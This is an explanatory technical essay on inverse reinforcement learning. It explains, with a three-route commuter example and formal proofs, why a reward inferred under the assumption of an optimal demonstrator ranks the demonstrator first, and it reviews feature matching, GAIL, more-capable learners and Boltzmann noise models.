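# Why a reward inferred from an assumed-optimal demonstrator cannot justify beating the demonstrator

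## Demonstrations, rewards and what counts as beating the demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone was trying to achieve from a record of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the algorithm infers the reward function from the behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it in 2000, although economists had long worked on a very similar problem, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

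The attraction is that rewards are hard to write. Rawat and Rust mention a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg: people do both without much thought and would struggle to put a number on every state of the egg. Records of people doing things are much easier to come by. The person or agent behind such a record is the demonstrator. (Much of the literature prefers "expert", which rather prejudges how good the behaviour was.)

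Alexander (2018) opens *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, with the goal of teaching machines to do what people do, "but better". Judging whether a reward inferred from a demonstrator can support the "better" requires a few definitions, because the answer depends on what the word means.

### States, policies and return

The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on s and a. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. Most authors discount this total by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

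The same total has a second form that makes policies easier to compare. Instead of following the agent through time, count how often it visits each pair of state and action. This count is the policy's occupancy:

d_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

where the sum runs over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. With γ = 0.9 the first step has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and the weights sum to one, so an occupancy is a set of proportions. To get the return, multiply each reward by the matching proportion and add up. That is the inner product of reward and occupancy:

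return of π = Σ r(s, a) · d_π(s, a) = r · d_π

Strictly, this is the discounted total times (1 − γ), so the 10 above becomes 1. The factor is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaled version throughout. The result depends on the agent's behaviour only through d and on how that behaviour is rewarded only through r.

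A commuter choosing among three routes to work, A, B and C, is about the simplest example. Counting everything the commuter cares about (time, tolls, hills, scenery), the routes are worth 10, 8 and 2. Each trip involves one decision, so occupancy is the share of trips on each route, and a policy with shares p_A, p_B and p_C has a return of 10p_A + 8p_B + 2p_C. The commuter is the demonstrator and drives B every day, for a return of 8.

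The demonstrator chooses B even though A is worth more, perhaps out of habit or because of a mistaken belief about the traffic on A. The learner cannot tell, because it sees only a log of choices (B, B, B, B) and never the numbers 10, 8 and 2.

### What the record leaves out

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes the typical dataset as a list of states, actions and next states, without rewards. In the offline setting, as Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) define it in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, the learner also has no further contact with the demonstrator or the environment. It cannot ask the commuter whether A ever came up, or test A by driving it.

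Lifting the restriction gives the learner more information, but it still doesn't reveal the reward. In the interactive setting that Viano and colleagues study, the learner acts for itself and asks what the demonstrator would do in the states it reaches, without observing any reward. It could ask the commuter a hundred mornings in a row and hear "B" each time. Many IRL methods also let the learner try things out in the environment, or give it a full model of how the environment responds. The learner can then discover that A takes eleven minutes, but it must still infer what eleven minutes on A are worth to the commuter.

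### Copying the actions

The simplest way to use the log is to copy the actions in it. Behavioural cloning treats the recorded state-action pairs as training examples and adjusts a policy until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. The method needs neither a reward nor a model of the environment, which *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists as its main convenience.

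Sources differ on whether cloning assumes an optimal demonstrator. Rawat and Rust write that it does not, while *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as relying on that assumption. The disagreement seems to be about how cloning is used. Cloning can fit a bad driver's actions just as well as a good driver's, and optimality is assumed only when someone treats the copied action as correct.

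A perfect copy has the same occupancy as the demonstrator, and therefore the same return under any reward function. Real copies tend to do worse. Small errors lead the policy into states that the demonstrations never covered, so a low error on the recorded data does not guarantee success once the policy acts. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about robots. How much these errors reduce the return is less settled than it used to be. Viano and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the apparent gap between cloning and interactive methods closes when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy accurately.

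In practice the loss can be large. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested a cloning method on eight Atari games. It scored below the average demonstration in all eight, with 13 against 14.5 in Breakout, for example, and 88 against 332.9 in Space Invaders. Their version had a harder task than usual because it was given only the screen images, without the recorded actions.

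### Inferring the reward instead

In IRL, an algorithm first looks for a reward function that explains the demonstrations, and then a planner or a reinforcement learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest return under that reward function.

One reason to infer a reward first is that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies, as Arora and Doshi (2018) argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the city closes route B, a policy copied from the commuter no longer works, but a fitted reward still gives some ordering of A and C. The largest published application, described by Barnes and colleagues (2023) in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, relies on this. It used about 110 million recorded trips to fit a reward for each stretch of road. An ordinary route search can then find the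 highest-reward path between any two points, including pairs that nobody in the data drove between.

The other reason is that the learner might improve on the demonstrator. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an agent with a learned reward can depart from the demonstrations and still serve the intent behind them. Brown and colleagues go further and argue that a learner that can work out what a poor demonstrator was trying to do should, in principle, do it better. For example, a commuter who wants a pleasant, quick drive but has never noticed route A would presumably like to be told about it.

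The fitted reward and the copy are learned from the same log, so anything the reward contains beyond the recorded choices has to come from the assumption that connects choices to rewards. In at least one important case, fitting a reward and copying are nearly the same computation. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning, the routine way to train a language model on expert responses, is equivalent under standard assumptions to a form of IRL.

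The usual assumption is that the demonstrator is optimal, meaning that no available policy has a higher true return than the demonstrator's. Arora and Doshi describe the field as one in which the observed agent follows an optimal policy for a reward the learner does not know. Kim and colleagues call the optimality assumption typical and try to do without it. This concern is as old as the method. Ng and Russell already listed suboptimal behaviour as a problem for later work, as Alexander notes.

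### The average demonstration and the best one

A policy beats the demonstrator if its true return is higher, meaning its return under the reward the demonstrator is really trying to achieve. The commuter who always drives B has a true return of 8, so any mix of A and B beats the commuter.

When a demonstrator's behavior varies, "beating the demonstrator" can mean beating either the average demonstration or the best one. Suppose the commuter took A on 10% of days, B on 80% and C on 10%. The average return would be 1 + 6.4 + 0.2 = 7.6, while the best single trip was worth 10. A policy that always drives B earns 8, so it beats the average demonstration but falls well short of the best one. The gap between the average and the best can be large. The Breakout demonstrations that Brown and colleagues used averaged 14.5 points, and the best of them scored 32; in the game Hero the figures were 6,742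 and 13,235. A Breakout policy that averages 20 would therefore beat the demonstrator by the first standard but not by the second.

The best demonstration is the more demanding standard, but a slightly odd one, because it compares a policy's average with a single lucky maximum. That maximum tends to rise with the number of demonstrations, even if the demonstrator gets no better. The standard makes more sense with several demonstrators, where the natural question is whether the learner outperforms the best person, not just the typical one.

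Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that definition and prove that exact imitation never meets it. A model that perfectly imitates a pool of experts, each equally likely to supply any given answer, reproduces the average of their answer distributions. Expected reward is linear in those distributions, so the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed that of the best expert.

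Inexact imitation can beat the demonstrator, however. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models on games by human players rated below a ceiling, then had each model almost always play the move to which it assigned the highest probability. The models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but a third, with a ceiling of 1500, did not exceed it. Choosing the most probable move amounts to a majority vote among the players, which removes blunders that different players make in different places. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the writings of 100 simulated experts. Each expert had only a fifth of the facts right, but the model answered more than 80% of queries correctly.

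A learner can sometimes do better than its demonstrators, but this kind of gain requires errors that vary across demonstrations. The varied commuter above allows a small gain. Always driving B raises the return from 7.6 to 8, because avoiding the occasional C day adds more than giving up the occasional A day takes away. The commuter who drives B every day allows no gain, because a majority vote over identical choices returns B again.

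### Predicted gain and true gain

Going from B to A requires some ground for thinking that A is better, and a fitted reward is supposed to supply it. Here two quantities are easy to run together. Write r_fit for the fitted reward, r_true for the true one and d_D for the demonstrator's occupancy. Then, for any policy π:

predicted gain = r_fit · (d_π − d_D)

true gain = r_true · (d_π − d_D)

The change in behaviour is the same in both lines, and only the reward differs. A learner that knows its environment can calculate the predicted gain. To calculate the true gain it would also need r_true, and if it had r_true it would have no reason to do IRL.

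Suppose an algorithm infers values of 3, 5 and 1 for the three routes from the commuter's log, under the assumption that the commuter chose optimally. The numbers are invented, and other values that are highest for B would fit the log equally well.

| Route | True value | True gain over B | Fitted value | Predicted gain over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +2 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
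| C | 2 | −6 | 1 | −4 |

The one real improvement appears as a loss. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a reward fitted under some other assumption might give C a value of 9, for a predicted gain of +4 and a true gain of −6. The size of a predicted gain carries little information, because doubling every fitted value doubles the gain without changing the choice of route. Only the gain's sign and how it ranks the alternatives could be useful.

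Researchers can check one quantity against the other when they already know the true reward. Arora and Doshi recommend judging a learned policy by its value under the true reward, but acknowledge that this limits the measure to test problems. Atari games and chess are suitable test problems because they have scores. Experimenters hide the score from the learner during training, then use it to evaluate the learned policy.

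Google Maps has no such score. Barnes and colleagues counted a suggested route as correct only if it exactly matched the one the traveller took. On that measure, routes chosen with their fitted reward were correct for about 50% of car journeys worldwide, against 43% for a baseline that looked for the fastest route and applied hand-tuned penalties. In Nottingham, the method even corrected the map, which marked a usable road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road, and the fitted reward came to reflect that. But no route can beat the drivers' own on this measure, because a different route would count as an error even if the traveller would have preferred it. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the demonstrated routes constrains what IRL can learn.

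People fit a reward instead of copying the demonstrator's actions largely because they hope to do better than the demonstrator. But when they fit it, they usually assume the demonstrator is optimal, meaning nothing can do better.

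## Why a reward fitted to an optimal demonstrator ranks the demonstrator first

If we assume the demonstrator is optimal, no policy can score higher than the demonstrator under the inferred reward, whatever the demonstrations show. Brown and colleagues blame this assumption for a "critical flaw" in existing IRL methods, which rarely do much better than the demonstrators they learn from. The proof is short, but it helps to separate its steps because the exceptions come from particular ones.

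### The proof

Call an occupancy attainable if some policy produces it in the environment at hand. Not every set of proportions qualifies. A robot that starts in the hall can't spend half its time in the kitchen and none in the only corridor between them. Under the optimality assumption, no attainable occupancy d has a higher true return than the demonstrator's occupancy d_D:

r_true · d_D ≥ r_true · d, for every attainable d

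The learner doesn't know r_true. It does know d_D, at least approximately, from the log, so it can put any candidate reward r through the same test. The candidates that pass make up the feasible reward set:

R(d_D) = { r : r · d_D ≥ r · d for every attainable d }

Ng and Russell characterised this set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Kim and colleagues write it as above, and also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, so that a doubled reward doesn't count as a new one.

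An IRL algorithm returns one member of the set as r_fit. Algorithms differ a great deal in how they choose, but every member passes the test, so for any attainable policy π:

predicted gain of π = r_fit · (d_π − d_D) ≤ 0

These steps never mention what the demonstrator did. If the commuter's log had shown route C every day, the same argument would have put C on top. A longer log doesn't help, because it only pins down d_D more precisely, and every reward that survives still ranks d_D first. Averaging over the survivors doesn't help either. In Bayesian IRL, as described by Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards instead of picking one. But a weighted average of feasible rewards is itself feasible (just add up the inequalities), so the average predicted gain can't be positive.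 (Allowing the demonstrator to fall short by a stated amount loosens the inequality, and predicted gains can then be positive up to that amount.)

Testing a reward against every policy sounds hopeless. With only 20 states and 5 actions there are about 95 trillion policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Linear programming gives a shortcut, which Kim and colleagues use. A reward r is feasible if and only if someone can assign a value v(s) to each state so that two conditions hold:

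- v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · (the average v of the next state), for every state s and action a
- (1 − γ) · (the average v of the starting state) = r · d_D

The first condition makes v an upper limit on the reward any policy could collect from each state onwards. The second means the demonstrator reaches that limit. Under a reward that meets both conditions, no policy can therefore collect more than the demonstrator, and the algorithm shows this without listing any alternative policies.

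### Applying the proof to the commuter

The commuter who drives B every day has an occupancy of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A reward is feasible if r_B is at least p_A·r_A + p_B·r_B + p_C·r_C for every split of trips. Sending all trips along A gives r_B ≥ r_A, and sending them all along C gives r_B ≥ r_C. Those two conditions are enough to make a reward feasible, since a weighted average of three numbers can't exceed the largest of them. A feasible reward can therefore rate A as high as B but no higher.

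| Values of A, B, C | Feasible? | Predicted gain of A | Predicted gain of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 1 | yes | −2 | −4 |
| 5, 5, 1 | yes | 0 | −4 |
| 1, 5, 5 | yes | −4 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 2 (the true values) | no | +2 | −6 |

With Kim and colleagues' scaling, the possible rewards fill a triangle with one route at each corner, and the feasible ones are the third of the triangle nearest B. The true values become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which lie in the third nearest A. The learner ruled out the true reward by assuming that the commuter is optimal, and further records of the commuter driving B cannot bring it back.

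A commuter who sometimes takes A or C is exactly optimal only if all three routes are worth the same, because otherwise moving every trip to the best route would raise the return. Even one odd trip in a thousand would require the three values to be equal. Real logs contain many odd trips, which is one reason most practical methods allow for random errors.

### Constant rewards and ties

A reward that gives the same number to every state and action is feasible whatever the demonstrator does. Brown and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any set of demonstrations optimal. Mario Martin, in lecture slides on IRL, lists this as a basic problem with Ng and Russell's constraints. Kim and colleagues warn that a solver given only the feasibility constraints may return a constant reward, depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

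Under a constant reward, every route ties with the demonstrator's. An optimiser given the values 5, 5 and 5 may choose A and beat the commuter. But if it chooses at random, its average true return is (10 + 8 + 2)/3, or about 6.7, which is worse than the commuter's 8.

A partial tie also gives no reason to expect an improvement. If the fitted rewards for A, B and C are 5, 5 and 1, an optimiser will choose A or B, and either is fine. But 1, 5 and 5 fits the log equally well, and then the optimiser will choose B or C. A list of B trips gives no reason to prefer one tie over the other. A predicted gain of zero is compatible with a true gain of +2 or −6. Someone might know that A is the better bet, perhaps from a map, but then the map is the reason to expect an improvement, and the fitted reward adds nothing.

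### Maximum-margin fitting

The usual way to rule out degenerate rewards is to require that the demonstrator win by a clear margin. As Martin explains, Ng and Russell choose, among the feasible rewards, one that makes the gap between the best action and the second best as large as possible. This eliminates the constant reward, but alternatives that could have tied with the demonstrator's choice now rank below it. If route values must lie between 0 and 1, fitting the commuter's log this way gives routes A, B and C values of 0, 1 and 0, so route A, which is actually the best of the three, gets the same value as route C.

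The best-known version of the idea is due to Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or which lane it is in. Each policy then has a list of feature expectations, μ(π), which gives the average discounted total of each feature, and its return is the inner product of the weights w and μ(π). (They leave out the factor of 1 − γ.) Starting from an arbitrary policy, the algorithm repeats these steps:

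1. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
2. Stop if t is no larger than a small tolerance ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights, and add it to the list.

Step 1 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to separate the demonstrator from the learner's attempts. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the "reward function" as a classifier that distinguishes the demonstrator from every strategy tried so far.

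The algorithm treats every apparent improvement on the demonstrator as a counterexample to the reward that produced it. The policy from step 3 is optimal under the current weights, so it scores at least as well as the demonstrator, and usually better. This looks like an exception to the proof, but the next pass through step 1 adds the policy to the list that the demonstrator must beat and looks for new weights under which the demonstrator scores higher.

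Later work made the margin depend on behaviour. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (2019), Ratliff and colleagues scaled it in 2006 with a measure of how closely a policy resembles the demonstrator's, so that a policy has to score lower the more it departs from the demonstrations. This suits close imitation but is a poor way to find a better policy. Brown and colleagues describe a 2018 Atari system that learned from demonstrations and thousands of human judgements about which clips were better. It often played significantly worse than the demonstrator, which they attribute to a margin term in its training that favoured the demonstrator's actions.

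### Feature matching as a floor and a ceiling

When Abbeel and Ng's algorithm stops, no admissible weights separate the demonstrator from the policies on the list by more than ε. It follows that some random mixture of those policies has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. Call the mixture π and write μ_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations. Then:

|true return of π − true return of the demonstrator|
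= |w_true · (μ(π) − μ_D)|
≤ ‖w_true‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖
≤ ε

The first step holds because return is linear in the features. The second follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: an inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The third holds because the true weights have length at most 1.

Most accounts present the result as reassuring. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that the learned policy will perform comparably to the expert even if the recovered reward is wrong. That is true, but the bound is on the absolute difference between their returns, so it also limits how far the learner can outperform the expert. Abbeel and Ng state only the lower bound in their theorem, and in their conclusion they promise performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's. The last line of their proof gives the two-sided bound, which allows the learner to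 be better by at most ε. When the match is exact, as Gleave and Toyer note, the two returns must be equal.

More data lowers the ceiling. With k features and a permitted failure probability of δ, Abbeel and Ng show that the following number of demonstrations is enough:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

Halving ε takes four times as many demonstrations, and it halves the most by which the learner could beat the demonstrator.

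The ceiling holds however badly the expert performs, so it does not depend on the optimality assumption. Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, "without necessarily succeeding". In a driving simulator, one of them drove in five styles for two minutes each, and their algorithm reproduced all five. In the style they called "nasty", the driver hit as many other cars as possible. The reward fitted to that style gave collisions a weight of +0.23, compared with −0.08 for the "nice" style. The algorithm would have learned to crash just as well from a careful driver who hit the cars because of poor eyesight.

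*Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) describes this family of methods as a search for the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall, which makes it easier to see where the ceiling comes from. A policy's worst-case shortfall is how far it scores below the demonstrator under the admissible reward that makes this gap largest. With Abbeel and Ng's rewards, the worst-case shortfall is the distance ‖μ(π) − μ_D‖, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when the features match.

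The reason is that the admissible weights are symmetric: whenever w is allowed, so is −w. Any change of behaviour that one reward favours, another penalises by the same amount. Moving from B to A gains 2 if A is worth 2 more than B, and loses 2 if it is worth 2 less. A learner that has to guard against both will stay on B. (Knowing in advance that some features are good and others bad breaks the symmetry.)

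Abbeel and Ng also offer a way around the ceiling, in which the designer inspects the list of policies and chooses one instead of mixing them. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list is guaranteed to do no worse than the demonstrator minus ε. The guarantee sets no upper limit, so another policy on the list could do much better. They chose their driving policies this way, by inspection after 30 iterations. Any resulting improvement is due to the designer, who can recognise good driving and so supplies information that the fitted reward lacks.

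Both the floor and the ceiling require the right features on the right scale. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) shows that a policy can match the features to within ε and still perform far from the expert if the algorithm's scaling differs from the true one. For example, a mismatch of 0.01 in the toll feature is a penny if tolls are measured in pounds, but ten pounds if they are measured in thousands of pounds.

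### Adversarial imitation

Feature matching requires someone to choose the features. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon match the whole occupancy instead. Their method, GAIL, trains two neural networks against each other, a discriminator and the learner's policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the policy is rewarded for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. As the policy improves, the discriminator learns to detect subtler differences, which the policy then learns to remove.

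Ho and Ermon also proved that IRL in general is the dual, in the optimisation sense, of finding a policy whose occupancy equals the demonstrator's. If each state-action pair is given a weight that penalises departures from the demonstrator's occupancy, the optimal weights form the cost function that IRL recovers (a cost is a reward with the sign reversed). Running reinforcement learning on this cost then leads back to the demonstrator's occupancy. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates GAIL's objective in these terms, as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies, with a bonus for randomness. This divergence is a measure of difference that is zero only when the occupancies are identical.

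A perfectly trained imitator is therefore a perfect copy, and its true gain is exactly zero.

Once the learner's behaviour is indistinguishable from the demonstrator's, the discriminator can only guess. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that a fully trained discriminator returns 0.5 for both parties' state-action pairs, so the learned reward becomes the degenerate constant on the behaviour the discriminator has seen. Before that point, the reward may not even be feasible. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) observes that nothing guarantees that the demonstrator's trajectories are optimal under the discriminator's reward. The feasible-set proof therefore doesn't always apply to GAIL, but the demonstrator's performance is still GAIL's ceiling, because its objective is to match the demonstrator.

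### True gains without a prediction, and predictions that signal an error

The proof limits predicted gains, not true ones. A learner can still beat an imperfect demonstrator by luck, as when an optimiser given the values 5, 5 and 1 happens to break the tie in favour of A. Imprecise matching can have the same effect. Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" policy had a collision total of 0.133, against the demonstrator's 0.117. If the aim was to hit as many cars as possible, the learner did slightly better. But in another style, which involved returning to the road to hit cars in the right lane, the learner's total was 0.057 against the demonstrator's 0.060. The fitted reward did not indicate in advance whether the learner's total would be higher or lower than the demonstrator's.

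Other guarantees leave more room for this kind of luck than feature matching does. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a setting that resembles fine-tuning language models on expert answers. A maths question may have millions of acceptable solutions and the learner needs only one, so they don't try to reproduce the demonstrator's distribution of answers. They prove that their learner's average score is at least the demonstrator's minus ε, with no upper bound. The learner still can't beat a demonstrator that is always right. It could beat one that is sometimes wrong, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

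If an optimiser reports a policy with a clearly positive predicted gain, the proof implies that the fitted reward lies outside the feasible set. The algorithm may have stopped too early, or had too few trips to estimate d_D properly. If the demonstrator is optimal, as the method assumes, the gain is a fitting error, and the consistent response is to refit the reward until the gain disappears, as Abbeel and Ng's loop does. The demonstrator may well not be optimal, as someone hoping for an improvement would like to believe. But the optimality assumption was the only thing connecting the log to the reward, so without it, trusting the gain requires some other premise.

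*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) gives an example of how such a surplus can arise. One common form of GAIL's reward is positive at every step, whatever the discriminator outputs, and the rewards stop when the task ends. If the reward is 1 per step and γ is 0.99, a demonstrator who finishes the task in ten steps collects about 9.6, while a policy that wanders forever collects 100. The wandering policy scores about ten times higher under the fitted reward only because it never finishes the task. A related method, adversarial IRL, can have the opposite problem. Its rewards tend to be negative early in training, so its agents often learn to end the episode quickly instead of imitating the demonstrator.

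### When the learner has more options than the demonstrator

The proof compares the demonstrator with every attainable policy, and so far "attainable" has meant attainable by both parties. If the learner can do things that the demonstrator couldn't, the comparison no longer covers everything. The optimality assumption then gives:

r_true · d_D ≥ r_true · d, for every d that the demonstrator could attain

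It puts no limit on the rest.

Suppose route A is open only to cars with an electronic toll tag, and the commuter doesn't have one. Driving B every day is then the commuter's best option, so the optimality assumption is true. From the log, the learner can infer only that B is worth at least as much as C. The true values of 10, 8 and 2 for A, B and C are therefore back in the feasible set, and a learner with a tag could gain 2 by taking A. In this case, the demonstrator can be optimal and still be beaten. But values of 0, 8 and 2 are also in the feasible set, so the learner still has no evidence that A is good. To conclude that it is, the learner needs a premise that lets it infer the value of routes the demonstrator couldn't take from the routes it took.

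In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) take as their standard case a person who operates a robot arm with a joystick that moves one axis at a time. The person knows where the arm should go and moves it there in slow, separate segments, though the arm could move along all its axes at once. They assume that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and acts optimally within the limits of the interface.

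The method ignores the demonstrator's actions and scores states by how close they are to the goal. A state n steps before the end of a demonstration has a proximity of δⁿ, for some δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.95, the goal scores 1, a state ten steps away scores 0.60 and one twenty steps away scores 0.36. A neural network learns these scores, and the learner's reward for each move is the resulting change in proximity.

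An earlier version of the idea trained the network to give low proximity to every state the learner visited outside the demonstrations, which discouraged the learner from looking for shortcuts. Li and colleagues give some of those states interpolated values. They run the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off, and count a state as reliable if the outputs vary no more than they do on the demonstrated states. When the learner's path leads from one reliable state to another, they interpolate between the two. For example, if a path leaves a state 20 steps from the goal and, eight moves later, reaches one that is 4 steps from the goal, the halfway point counts as 12 steps away. All other unfamiliar states keep a target of zero. The method ignores most of the interpolated values early in training and phases them in gradually.

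This only works if the learner can try things out, because the interpolation needs paths that the learner has travelled. The preference for speed comes from discounting. Without it, the rewards along a path add up to the proximity of its last state minus that of its first, so the demonstrator's slow route and the learner's quick one would tie. The designers' assumption that someone struggling with a joystick would prefer to arrive sooner is reasonable, but the demonstrations don't establish it.

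The simplest test was a grid in which the demonstrator could move only horizontally and vertically, and went along the top row and then down the right-hand side. The learner could also move diagonally. Only Li and colleagues' method found the diagonal shortcut, and the alternatives (including cloning and GAIL) stayed on the demonstrated path. In a simulated maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the learner's range of acceleration:

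| Method | Reached the goal | Actions outside the demonstrator's range |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |
| GAIL | 69% | 71% |
| GAIL without action labels | 51% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 12% | 69% |

The learner in the third row used the extra acceleration all the time and still failed about half of its attempts. More options are not much use without a reward that covers them. The gain over the earlier proximity method was smaller, with an average of 100 steps compared with 113.

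On a real robot arm, the learned policy picked up an object in 12 seconds, while a cloned policy that reproduced the operator's segmented movements took 100. That is about eight times faster, although Li and colleagues call it ten. When the demonstrator and learner worked under the same limits, the method was only competitive with the alternatives. We would expect this from the proof, since equal limits leave the learner nothing to exploit.

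How far the results generalize depends on the states that no one demonstrated. The method assumes that any path between two familiar states makes steady progress, and that unfamiliar states off such paths are worthless. Both are guesses, and they were good ones in the grid because the cells in the middle were empty and harmless. But suppose the operator had steered around a wine glass. If the arm could knock the glass over and still reach the goal, the interpolation would score the path through the glass as progress, because the method assumes that the joystick is the only reason for detours. The paper acknowledges a different limit, which is that the task needs a clear goal state.

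### Moving to a new environment

A change in the environment also changes which policies are attainable. When route B closes, beating the commuter's old policy is easy, so it is fairer to compare with what the commuter would do after the closure. The fitted reward may be little help with this comparison, because the rewards 3, 5, 1 and 1, 5, 3 fit the log equally well but rank the two remaining routes in opposite orders.

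Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to settle such questions by collecting demonstrations in several environments. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward. Their algorithm selects the environment for each new demonstration, favouring those that would reveal the most uncertain parts of the reward. On 100 random mazes, a version of it did as well with 20 demonstrations as a simple rotation through the mazes did with 100.

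The measure of success is how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy under the true reward in each environment. This shortfall can't be negative, so a transferred reward can at most match an optimal demonstrator in an environment where nobody recorded one. For environments outside the training set, the bound also includes an error that more demonstrations in the old environments can't reduce. The tests used small environments of 20 or 49 states and a demonstrator who was optimal apart from a known amount of randomness. If the demonstrator is worse than that, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how much worse.

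## Treating the demonstrator's errors as random noise

Few people make the same choice every time, so most practical IRL methods assume that the demonstrator favours better options but sometimes makes mistakes at random. A learner that infers the reward and avoids these mistakes should then do better than the demonstrator, a prediction that the optimality assumption ruled out.

The usual model of the slips is the Boltzmann model, which many authors call "softmax" or "Boltzmann rationality". For a single choice among options with values v_a, the probability of each option is:

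p_a = exp(β·v_a) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(β·v_b) over all options b

The inverse temperature β controls how random the choices are. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With β = 1, an option worth 2 more than another is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, so mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than mistakes that lose a little.

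### Two ways to value an action

When a choice leads to further choices, the model needs a value for each action in each state. IRL researchers define this value in two ways, which can rank the same actions in opposite orders.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·Q*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. They start with a prior distribution over rewards and update it according to how probable each reward makes the recorded actions. They then optimise the average reward under the updated distribution, and prove that this gives the highest expected return.

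The tests of Bayesian IRL used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of flawed demonstrator. One had stopped learning a little early, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The learned policies lost less return than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, but they weren't compared with the demonstrators, so the result doesn't establish that the learner beat them. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Bayesian IRL to finding policies that do well under an unknown reward, either on average or in the worst cases.

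Maximum-entropy IRL starts from whole trajectories. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the distribution over trajectories that matches the demonstrator's average features and is otherwise as random as possible. If actions have predictable results, this makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The same distribution follows from choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(β·Q_soft(s, a)), where:

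Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (the average V_soft of the next state)

V_soft(s) = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(β·Q_soft(s, a)), summing over the actions a

V_soft is a softened maximum. It is always at least the value of the best action, and it rises with the number of good alternatives. Two actions worth 0 each give a V_soft of ln 2/β, while a single action worth 0 gives 0. (Ziebart and colleagues leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1.)

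Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good routes between two points. Routes 1 and 2 share a road at first and fork later, while route 3 is separate from the start. Under the Q* form, the driver sees two equally good options at the start and takes each half the time, so route 3 gets 50% of trips and the other two get 25% each. Under the soft form, each route gets a third. The shared road leads to two routes, so its soft value is higher by ln 2/β and it gets twice as many trips as route 3. Oddly, the Q* form can also give different probabilities for the return journey, because the routes branch in a different order.

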